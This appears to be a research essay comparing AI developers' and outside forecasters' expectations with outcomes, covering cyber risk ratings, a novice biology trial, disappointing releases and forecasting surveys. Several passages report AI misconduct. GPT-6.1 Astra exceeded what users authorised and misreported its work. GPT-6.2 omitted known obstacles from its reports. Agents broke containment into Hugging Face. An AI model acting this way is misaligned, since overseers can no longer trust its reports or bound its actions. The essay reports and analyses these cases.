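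GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High, and OpenAI repeated the November forecast word for word in its system card. GPT-5.3-Codex came 57 days after the December notice. The *GPT-5.3-Codex system card* again cited a lack of definitive evidence and said OpenAI was taking precautions because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to reach High. Altman went further in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", a claim much easier to disprove than the system card's.

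OpenAI was still using both descriptions in August 2026. Its system card said it was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High, while its notice about Astra that month said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High threshold. It is unclear from this whether OpenAI had resolved the uncertainty or just stopped mentioning it.

The general forecast still looks sound. OpenAI wrote in November that models would cross the threshold in "the near future," and by April Anthropic's Mythos Preview was writing exploits for zero-days in major operating systems. The deadline was loose, but five months probably meets it.

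### Astra and the Critical level

The August 2026 warning differed from the earlier ones because OpenAI was already testing the model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances and that the company had reached its conclusion the night before. The warning was therefore an unusually quick report of test results, and it provides little evidence of what OpenAI had expected when it began training Astra.

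OpenAI then paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This suggests that it hadn't expected to need those controls so soon, though it may instead have foreseen the need and put off the expense.

The pause delayed one model, but OpenAI moved most of the computing this freed to other models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the difference. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

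On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. This time OpenAI claimed the ability outright. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of old flaws on which Mythos Preview had done well in April. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that it had not been asked to find. OpenAI also worked with experts to test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, and it went from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system.

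That is much stronger evidence than OpenAI offered for either of its first High ratings. A model has to meet only one of the two conditions for Critical, and OpenAI's summary of the rating follows the first, which requires exploits across "many" well-protected systems. The expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system, though the company may have had more results than it published. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

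### Why a precautionary rating is not a forecast

A developer that cannot exclude a dangerous ability has to weigh the cost of safeguards against the harm they might prevent. If p is the probability that the model has the ability, D the damage that safeguards would then avert and S their cost, they are worth having when

p × D > S

If the damage would be 50 times the cost of protection, protecting a model is worthwhile whenever p, the chance that it has the ability, is above 2%. Suppose a developer has 20 models, each with a 5% chance of having the ability. It should protect all 20, although on average only one will have the ability. Someone who scored the ratings as forecasts would count about 19 of the 20 as errors, even though the developer was right to protect every model.

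An outsider would need probabilities to score such ratings fairly, and neither company gave any in these announcements. OpenAI describes its framework as a guide for identifying progress and then planning for it, but the forecasts in its notices and system cards give only a direction and, at most, a timeframe of "the near future".

A rating can also rise because the tests have become too easy. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the biology trial described below, explained in a post for METR (2026) that developers used to rule out risks by showing that models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Once models beat experts on most such tests, a developer can no longer use those tests to rule out much risk, whether or not the models can help anyone in a laboratory.

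Ratings below a threshold are easier to score because they rule something out. If a novice had made a dangerous virus with o3's help, OpenAI's June 2025 rating of o3 would have been clearly wrong. Its November rating of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in cybersecurity could have been proved wrong in a similar way.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best available check on the biology ratings. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22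 August 2025 to work out how to do five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher or written instructions.

Three of the tasks model the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group.

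The models did help with parts of the work. People who used them succeeded at growing cells 68.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% for people who didn't, and succeeded about six days earlier. They also did at least somewhat better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong chemicals, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

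The trial was too small to rule out a fairly large benefit from language models, because far fewer participants succeeded than the 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them that its designers had assumed. At the rates observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

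Some features of the trial may have made the models look weak. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of sick cells might have got them better advice. Those who used the models more did not do better, which counts a little against this explanation. Participants were also less experienced than the "novice actors with basic relevant training" in OpenAI's definition. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks.

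Computer-based exercises give a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of eight sets of such problems, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Language models evidently help novices much more with answering hard questions about a protocol than with carrying it out by hand. A developer that relies mainly on written tests before a launch will tend to overestimate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

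### What the trial implies for the ratings

The trial's relevance to each rating depends on which models participants could use. They had o3 and Claude Opus 4 throughout, and GPT-5 from 7 August. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent, the first model that OpenAI treated as High, so they did not test it.

OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High holds up well, though the trial was small. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 look like precautions against an ability that the model probably didn't have to any great degree, at least when complete beginners used it. That doesn't make them a mistake, since Anthropic had never claimed that the model had crossed the threshold. GPT-5 was available for only about the last two weeks of the trial, which is too short to say much about it.

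Righetti argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial proves they are needed. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and safeguards can take months to develop. A company that waited for proof would have released several more models in the meantime. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a large biology benchmark, so he thinks researchers could run a similar trial twice a year to check whether the benchmarks are misleading.

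Outside forecasters had put numbers on their expectations, and they were clearly too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known:

| Group | Forecast without language models | Forecast with language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
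| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts are medians. The result was lower than the forecasters and the trial's designers expected. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. OpenAI and Anthropic published no forecast of the trial in their notices, so it is unknown whether they would have been more accurate.

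After seeing the result, the forecasters expected that if someone repeated the trial, 7% of novices using language models would succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts could be badly wrong, but repeating the trial would test them.

### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an AI system working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and one closer to a full researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which cites Engadget. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

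OpenAI's staff had come to rely on agents. The typical researcher made modest use of them in January, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. By then the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek points out that this shows how much work people were handing over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

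The evidence on how well the agents did is weaker. Among tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention, and these tasks are shorter than the few days specified in the definition. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

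None of this contradicts the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction, which human interns also need. OpenAI was on time by its own definition, but that definition was easy to meet because it sets no success rate and no limit on the amount of help. A system that occasionally completed a three-day task with regular corrections would qualify.

A target differs from a forecast because the company can direct money and people towards it, so meeting one is evidence of good planning as well as foresight. OpenAI chose a date eleven months ahead, and by that date it at least had agents that its researchers used every day, so it had not badly misjudged its own progress.

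The 2028 goal should be easier to judge. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. In August 2026, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

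## Models and products that fell short

OpenAI announced its research intern on time, under a definition that was easy to meet. Other expectations were harder to reinterpret, and developers missed some of them. When a release disappoints, the model may be weaker than its developer expected, the product built around it may work badly, or the developer may have promised more in its publicity than its staff believed. People tend to blame the model in all three cases, but the developer overestimated the model only in the first.

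### Galactica's three days online

On 15 November 2022 Meta introduced Galactica, a language model for scientists, with a public demo that it encouraged everyone to try (Slashdot, *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*). Its training data included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised it as able to summarise the literature, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles (VentureBeat, 2023). Users found that many of its answers sounded scientific but were false. Meta took the demo down on 17 November.

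*Galactica* (2022), Meta's paper on its model of the same name, reports that the model scored 20.4% on MATH, a benchmark of contest problems, compared with 8.8% for Google's PaLM, which had more than four times as many parameters. On a test of equations written in LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific writing, Galactica scored 68.2% and the latest GPT-3 scored 49.0%. I see no reason to doubt these figures, but PaLM was a flattering comparison, since Google's Minerva had already reached 50% on MATH that June. Neither test measures how often a model invents facts when a user asks it for an encyclopedia article.

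The problems with Meta's Galactica were mostly with the product and its publicity. According to The Conversation, Meta's chief AI scientist complained about the public's response, which suggests that the company had not expected it. Thirteen days after Meta withdrew the demo, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up but became a huge success. OpenAI had called ChatGPT a research preview, while Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for working with scientific knowledge. People probably tolerate more mistakes from a chatbot than from a reference work.

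### How Orion became GPT-4.5

Orion was OpenAI's code name for the successor to GPT-4. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had meant to release it as GPT-5. OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

By then the press had been reporting disappointment inside OpenAI for three months. In November 2024, The Information cited employees who said that Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than GPT-4's over GPT-3. They also said the model was not reliably better at some tasks, particularly coding, though it was notably stronger at summaries and emails, according to Digital Trends. In December, The Wall Street Journal reported that, after 18 months of work, two rounds of training had produced less impressive results than OpenAI had hoped. The first round had run more slowly than planned, according to ITdaily's account of that report.

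The newspapers' sources for all of this were anonymous. But the reports agree with one another, and they appeared before the release, so the sources were not adjusting their memories to fit the reviews. The price of the finished model made its modest gains harder to justify. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI systems, lists it at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

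The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, concluded from Orion's change of name that it probably "never met the expectations so-called scaling laws had implied" (Marcus, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*). This conflates a model's loss, which scaling laws predict, with its usefulness. Orion could have matched the predicted loss exactly and still disappointed the people who tried to write programs with it.

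I would count Orion as a downward surprise about ability, because OpenAI seems to have expected a model good enough to be called GPT-5 and did not get one. The publicity, unusually, was modest. OpenAI "went out of its way to lower expectations" at the launch, according to Palazzolo, Holmes and Muppidi, in *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Underwhelms; Is Poolside Worth $5 Billion?*

### Llama 4 Behemoth

When Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it previewed Behemoth, the largest model in the family, as "one of the smartest LLMs in the world" and said publicly that it already outperformed rivals on certain tests (PYMNTS's *Meta Delays Rollout of Behemoth AI Model Amid Performance Concerns*).

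Less than six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release to "fall or later", after an earlier delay to June. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. According to RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*, engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially, and some staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance to justify a release. Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, followed in April 2026.

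Meta's claim about the tests may still have been true, because a company that chooses which results to mention can nearly always find some on which its model wins. If four models are equally good and chance decides which comes top on each of 20 tests, each model will lead on about five. The smaller Llama 4 models are a reason for extra caution because, according to investingLive (2025), Meta later admitted tuning the versions it submitted to leaderboards specifically for those tests.

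Meta's model and its publicity both fell short, though this is easier to establish for the publicity. Meta's staff evidently hoped for more than they got, but the reports include no figure for what they had expected.

### GPT-5 and what Altman had promised

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. About two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had said on Theo Von's podcast that the model had answered a question he didn't fully understand and had left him feeling useless. At the launch he compared it to an expert with a PhD. Both remarks raised expectations, but neither was a testable prediction.

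Many users were unimpressed with GPT-5. Futurism reported that people on social media called it a major step back, and that some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money. Its test results were mixed. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, reported that GPT-5 led some benchmarks in OpenAI's own evaluations and solved 74.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench, but trailed competing models on some independent tests of abstract reasoning.

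GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models behind a router, a program that chooses which model answers. Once users reached their usage limits, the router sent their questions to smaller versions, so some of the people who complained about GPT-5 had probably been judging a weaker version of it.

GPT-5 was roughly in line with measured trends. METR's January 2026 table gives it a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes, above the 100 or so that the old doubling time of seven months, counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have implied. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 was slightly below trend. It scores 150, and o1, released eight months earlier, scores 142. That gain equals 12 points a year, compared with the 15 or so that Epoch gives for the period since spring 2024.

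The same index may help explain why GPT-5 disappointed people. GPT-4 scores 126, so two thirds of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had already reached the public with o1. Someone who had last used GPT-4 would have noticed a large change, but the people most eager to try GPT-5 had been using the models released in between.

Futurism also claims that OpenAI knew beforehand that GPT-5 would not live up to the publicity. If so, the launch is an example of exaggerated marketing more than of poor forecasting. The claim is believable because OpenAI's staff had already been disappointed by Orion, which they had intended to release as GPT-5, but it comes from a publication hostile to the company.

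### Gemini 3.5 Pro: a missed date

Google announced a new family of models in *Gemini 3.5* in May 2026. It released a fast, cheaper model that day and wrote that the larger one, 3.5 Pro, was already in use inside the company and would follow "next month".

Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June release date and was still unreleased on 16 July (Southern, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*). Bloomberg reported that Google had found the model's coding too weak and in late June had added more programming examples to its training data. The new data helped less than Google expected, so the company restarted training (Business Today, 2026, *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*). On 30 September a spokesperson confirmed that Google no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro, according to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after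 months of delays*.

This is one of the clearest recorded cases of a model falling short of its developer's expectations. Google set a deadline a few weeks away for a model its own staff were already using, and missed it. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the retraining also disappointed, which is more telling because engineers had chosen the new data to fix a known weakness.

However, Google could have missed the date without misjudging the model's ability. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models around the same time, so coding ability that looked acceptable in May may have looked poor by July. In that case, Google misjudged its competitors. Current and former employees also blamed layers of management and overlapping coding projects, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*. Bureaucracy is a better explanation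 for a late launch than for a training run that did not help enough.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: able but unreliable

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", including a tendency to give up when a task became hard (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). But it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or accurately report the work it had done. In internal tests it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

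The product fell short of OpenAI's standard, although by this account the model was better at finishing its work. The improvement and the fault may be connected, because a model that keeps trying when a task gets hard has more opportunities to do something nobody authorised. OpenAI had found in July that the agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely gave up.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". In its summary, OpenAI wrote that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work (quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. Outsiders would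 need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to judge how much of the problem OpenAI fixed in seven weeks.

### Late forecasts and wrong ones

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026.

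The forecast did not come true by its September deadline. Eight months later, even Anthropic, which makes one of the leading coding models, was probably still short of 90%. Its figure of "over 80%" does not exclude 90%, but a company that had passed 90% would probably have given the higher number. Amodei's forecast also covered other companies, most of which have less reason than Anthropic to hand their programming to Claude.

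Yet the share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025. If it then rose at a constant rate, it was around 40% when Amodei's deadline passed, about 50 percentage points below his prediction. A sceptic who had predicted in March 2025 that the share would stay below 10% until mid-2026 would have been off by more than 70 points. Amodei was right to expect a very large change soon, but he expected it too early.

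A forecast with a deadline is a miss if the event has not happened by then. If the event happens later, the forecast was only early, but the forecaster cannot claim that until it does. The difference matters considerably to people making plans, because their preparations are still useful if the event comes late but wasted if it never comes. OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 had no deadline, so it could not miss in this way.

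OpenAI released GPT-5 well after it had meant to, and it was apparently wrong about how it would get to a better model. It seems to have expected a larger model of the GPT-4 kind to earn the name GPT-5. GPT-4.5, a model of that kind, could not work through a problem in a long series of steps before answering, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 to do so.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. Heads of AI companies rarely say this in public, so the remark deserves some weight, though he was recalling an earlier expectation and did not say how far off it was. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An executive waiting for agents to take over routine office work could reasonably be disappointed, even though a security team had reason to find them more capable than expected.

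### Why weak models leave few traces

Developers have several ways to avoid announcing that a model disappointed them. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. Meta postponed Behemoth, for which it had never publicly given a release date. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year but never released a model by that name. Companies can also abandon models before outsiders know they exist, so outsiders can't count these cases.

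The public record could overstate how often models exceed expectations if developers release fewer of the disappointing ones. Suppose developers train 20 models, and ten turn out better than expected and ten worse. They release nine of the better ones as planned but only four of the worse ones. Of the 13 models the public sees, 69% exceeded expectations, compared with half of all 20.

Journalists reveal some failures that developers don't announce. They are keen to cover trouble at famous companies, and disappointed employees sometimes talk to them. The public learned of the problems with Orion, Behemoth and Gemini 3.5 Pro mainly because staff spoke to The Information, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. Small developers attract fewer reporters, so their weak models are more likely to go unnoticed.

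A cancelled or withdrawn model is not always a failure. In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would no longer release o3 as a separate model. Al-Sibai's *As Hype Fades, OpenAI Suddenly Cancels Release of Its Hot Upcoming AI* presented the decision as a sign of fading enthusiasm. OpenAI released o3 two months later, and in May Heelan reported that the model had found a previously unknown flaw in Linux.

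On 18 November 2026, seven weeks after announcing Gemini 4 Argon, Google replaced it in its app with a model called Neon. Google published no detailed explanation, but Neon beat Argon at coding and tool use, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). Argon may have fallen short of Google's expectations, or Google may have built a better model sooner than it had planned.

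## Whether the surprises ran mostly upward

Of 28 expectations that can be compared with an outcome, 13 were too low, nine were too high and six were about right. Upward surprises outnumber downward ones only because the count includes people's recollections and the errors of outside forecasters.

The table sorts the expectations into test scores, skills (including general ability), usefulness and harm. Under "evidence", "forecast" means a number and "statement" means a claim in words, both made before the outcome was known.

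| Kind | Who | Expectation | Evidence | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | DeepMind | Even odds against Lee Sedol | Statement | AlphaGo won 4–1 | Up |
| Score | DeepMind | No gain in strength from dropping human games | Statement | AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 | Up |
| Score | OpenAI | A value for GPT-4's loss | Forecast | Very close | Met |
| Score | OpenAI | GPT-4's coding results | Forecast | Mostly close | Met |
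| Score | OpenAI | Olympiad gold unlikely in 2025 | Recollection | Gold | Up |
| Score | Outside forecasters | 13% on MATH in 2022 | Forecast | 50% | Up |
| Score | Outside forecaster | 79.4% on MMLU for GPT-4 | Forecast | 86.4% | Up |
| Score | Epoch AI researcher | 25% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | Forecast | OpenAI reported that score a year early | Up |
| Score | METR's trend | A 150-minute time horizon in late 2025 | Forecast | 320 minutes | Up |
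| Skill | OpenAI | No French from GPT-2 | Recollection | Weak translation | Up |
| Skill | OpenAI | Better learning from prompts in GPT-3 | Preparation | Large gains | Met |
| Skill | OpenAI | No programming by GPT-3 | Recollection | Short working programs | Up |
| Skill | DeepSeek | No self-correction by R1-Zero | Recollection | It rechecked its own work | Up |
| Skill | OpenAI | Orion good enough to be GPT-5 | Recollection | OpenAI named it GPT-4.5 | Down |
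| Skill | Meta | Behemoth a leading model | Statement | Meta postponed it | Down |
| Skill | Google | Gemini 3.5 Pro ready in June 2026 | Statement | Google dropped it | Down |
| Skill | Anthropic | Models soon better at exploiting flaws | Statement | 181 Firefox exploits a month later | Met |
| Skill | OpenAI | High cyber ability "in the near future" | Statement | Mythos Preview, within five months | Met |
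| Skill | OpenAI | Millennium problems "very far away" | Statement | A claimed proof 14 months later | Up |
| Use | OpenAI | At most 100,000 ChatGPT users in a week | Preparation and recollection | A million in five days | Up |
| Use | Meta | Galactica helpful to scientists | Statement | Meta withdrew the demo in days | Down |
| Use | Anthropic | 90% of code by AI by September 2025 | Forecast | Probably under half, even at Anthropic | Down |
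| Use | OpenAI | A research intern by September 2026 | Statement | On time, by its own definition | Met |
| Use | Meta | Faster progress by agents | Recollection | Slower | Down |
| Use | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra ready in October 2026 | Preparation | OpenAI cancelled the release | Down |
| Harm | OpenAI | Early misuse of GPT-2 | Statement | Little visible misuse in 2019 | Down |
| Harm | OpenAI | Agents contained during tests | Preparation | They broke into Hugging Face | Up |
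| Harm | Outside forecasters | 27% of novices able to do core virus work with AI | Forecast | 5.2% | Down |

The table excludes precautionary ratings, such as those for Claude Opus 4 and Astra, because a company that cannot rule out a danger has not predicted it. It also excludes AlphaFold and GPT-5, because nobody at either developer had recorded a prediction specific enough to test.

The second count drops the six cases that rest on recollection alone and the five in which the expectation came from outside the developer.

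| Kind | All cases: up / met / down | Second count: up / met / down |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 7 / 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 0 |
| Skills | 4 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 2 |
| Use | 1 / 1 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Harm | 1 / 0 / 2 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Total | 13 / 6 / 9 | 5 / 6 / 6 |

Neither total is strong evidence of a tendency. Tossing a fair coin 22 times gives 13 or more heads about a quarter of the time, and tossing it 11 times gives five or fewer half the time. These cases are also less informative than coin tosses, because nobody drew them at random and several come from the same company.

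The second total also depends on a few judgements. Three of its six downward cases are releases that Meta, Google and OpenAI postponed or cancelled. If stronger competitors or stricter safety standards explain those decisions, only three downward surprises about the models remain, against five upward ones. However, the number in the ChatGPT case comes from later accounts, and a stricter reader would drop it.

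The difference between test scores and usefulness is somewhat better supported than the totals. Nobody in the table clearly overestimated a test score, while most of the misses about usefulness were downward in both counts. But the two upward surprises about scores that remain in the second count both come from Demis Hassabis's 2016 remarks about Go, so they are little evidence of how well developers now predict language models' scores.

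### How the evidence is biased

Relying on people's memories biases the count toward upward surprises. Four of the six recollections describe a model that did more than its makers expected, which is consistent with people mostly retelling striking successes. Developers also keep many weak models private, which biases the count in the same direction, although leaks to journalists partly correct for this.

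Publicity can add surprises to the record in either direction. A company that says its model amazed its own staff is advertising the model and adding an upward surprise, while a company that promises too much adds a downward one. Marcus, in *Promises are cheap*, argues that technology executives have learned they can make bold predictions without consequences. One of his examples is Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who had hinted that GPT-5 would be vastly better than GPT-4. That example is weaker than Marcus suggests, since GPT-5 was well ahead of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

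Warnings can inflate expectations as much as promises do. In April 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told Axios that AI employees with their own memories, roles and passwords would begin to appear on company networks within a year, and warned security teams about the problems this would cause. A year later, Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be* (2026) called the forecast "dead wrong". Adding more such remarks to the table would probably make the surprises look mostly downward.

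A developer that "predicts" the abilities of a model it already has makes its foresight look better than it was. Anthropic was already using an early Mythos Preview when it wrote that models would soon get better at exploiting flaws. Publishing forecasts only with their results, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, has a similar effect. Both practices inflate the number of forecasts counted as met and hide cases where models did better or worse than forecast.

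### Forecasters who answered beforehand

Forecasting tournaments avoid several of these problems because everyone answers the same question before the outcome is known, and nobody can quietly withdraw a bad answer. But the tournaments record what outsiders expected, so they can't replace the missing expectations of developers.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those were about AI milestones: scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages), and the olympiad gold medal. On these four questions, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

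The specialists' record is not terrible. They gave the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance, so it was barely a surprise. The four outcomes are also correlated, because the same advances in language models drove all of them. But the superforecasters clearly expected too little progress.

They were too optimistic about some other technologies. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

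In another survey, at the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of the year from 421 people who expected rapid progress. It reached most of them through X and its newsletter. About half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI helped analyse the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
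|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for model autonomy to medium | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
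| OpenAI raises its rating for biological and similar weapons to high | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(The first, second and fifth starting scores include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was being prepared or answered.)

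This group did well on benchmarks. Two median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On Cybench, some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion.

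Epoch AI also concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models can help a novice make a biological weapon. The evidence is weak because the forecasting question was about OpenAI's rating, which the company had raised as a precaution. The laboratory trial with novices did not test GPT-5.2, the model that Epoch AI thinks met the standard, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

### The current panel

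The Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, so they gave their forecasts some thought. Most of the panel's forecasts won't resolve for years, but some can already be checked against what has happened.

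In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump is real but rests on a handful of problems. The set had only 15, as a reader pointed out below the post, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and three different problems in total.

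Similarly, Mythos Preview nearly reached the panel's forecast for the longest 80% time horizon in 2026 before the survey closed. By then the panellists had also raised their general expectations of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers with those from nine months earlier, on a ten-level scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The average rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters.

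Todd (2026), a member of the panel, reviews these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most panellists had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. The largest error he reports comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

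Todd makes an exception for the heads of AI companies. He thinks they were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Dario Amodei's forecast about code roughly fits this. If Todd is right, company leaders and outside forecasters erred in opposite directions about the same models.

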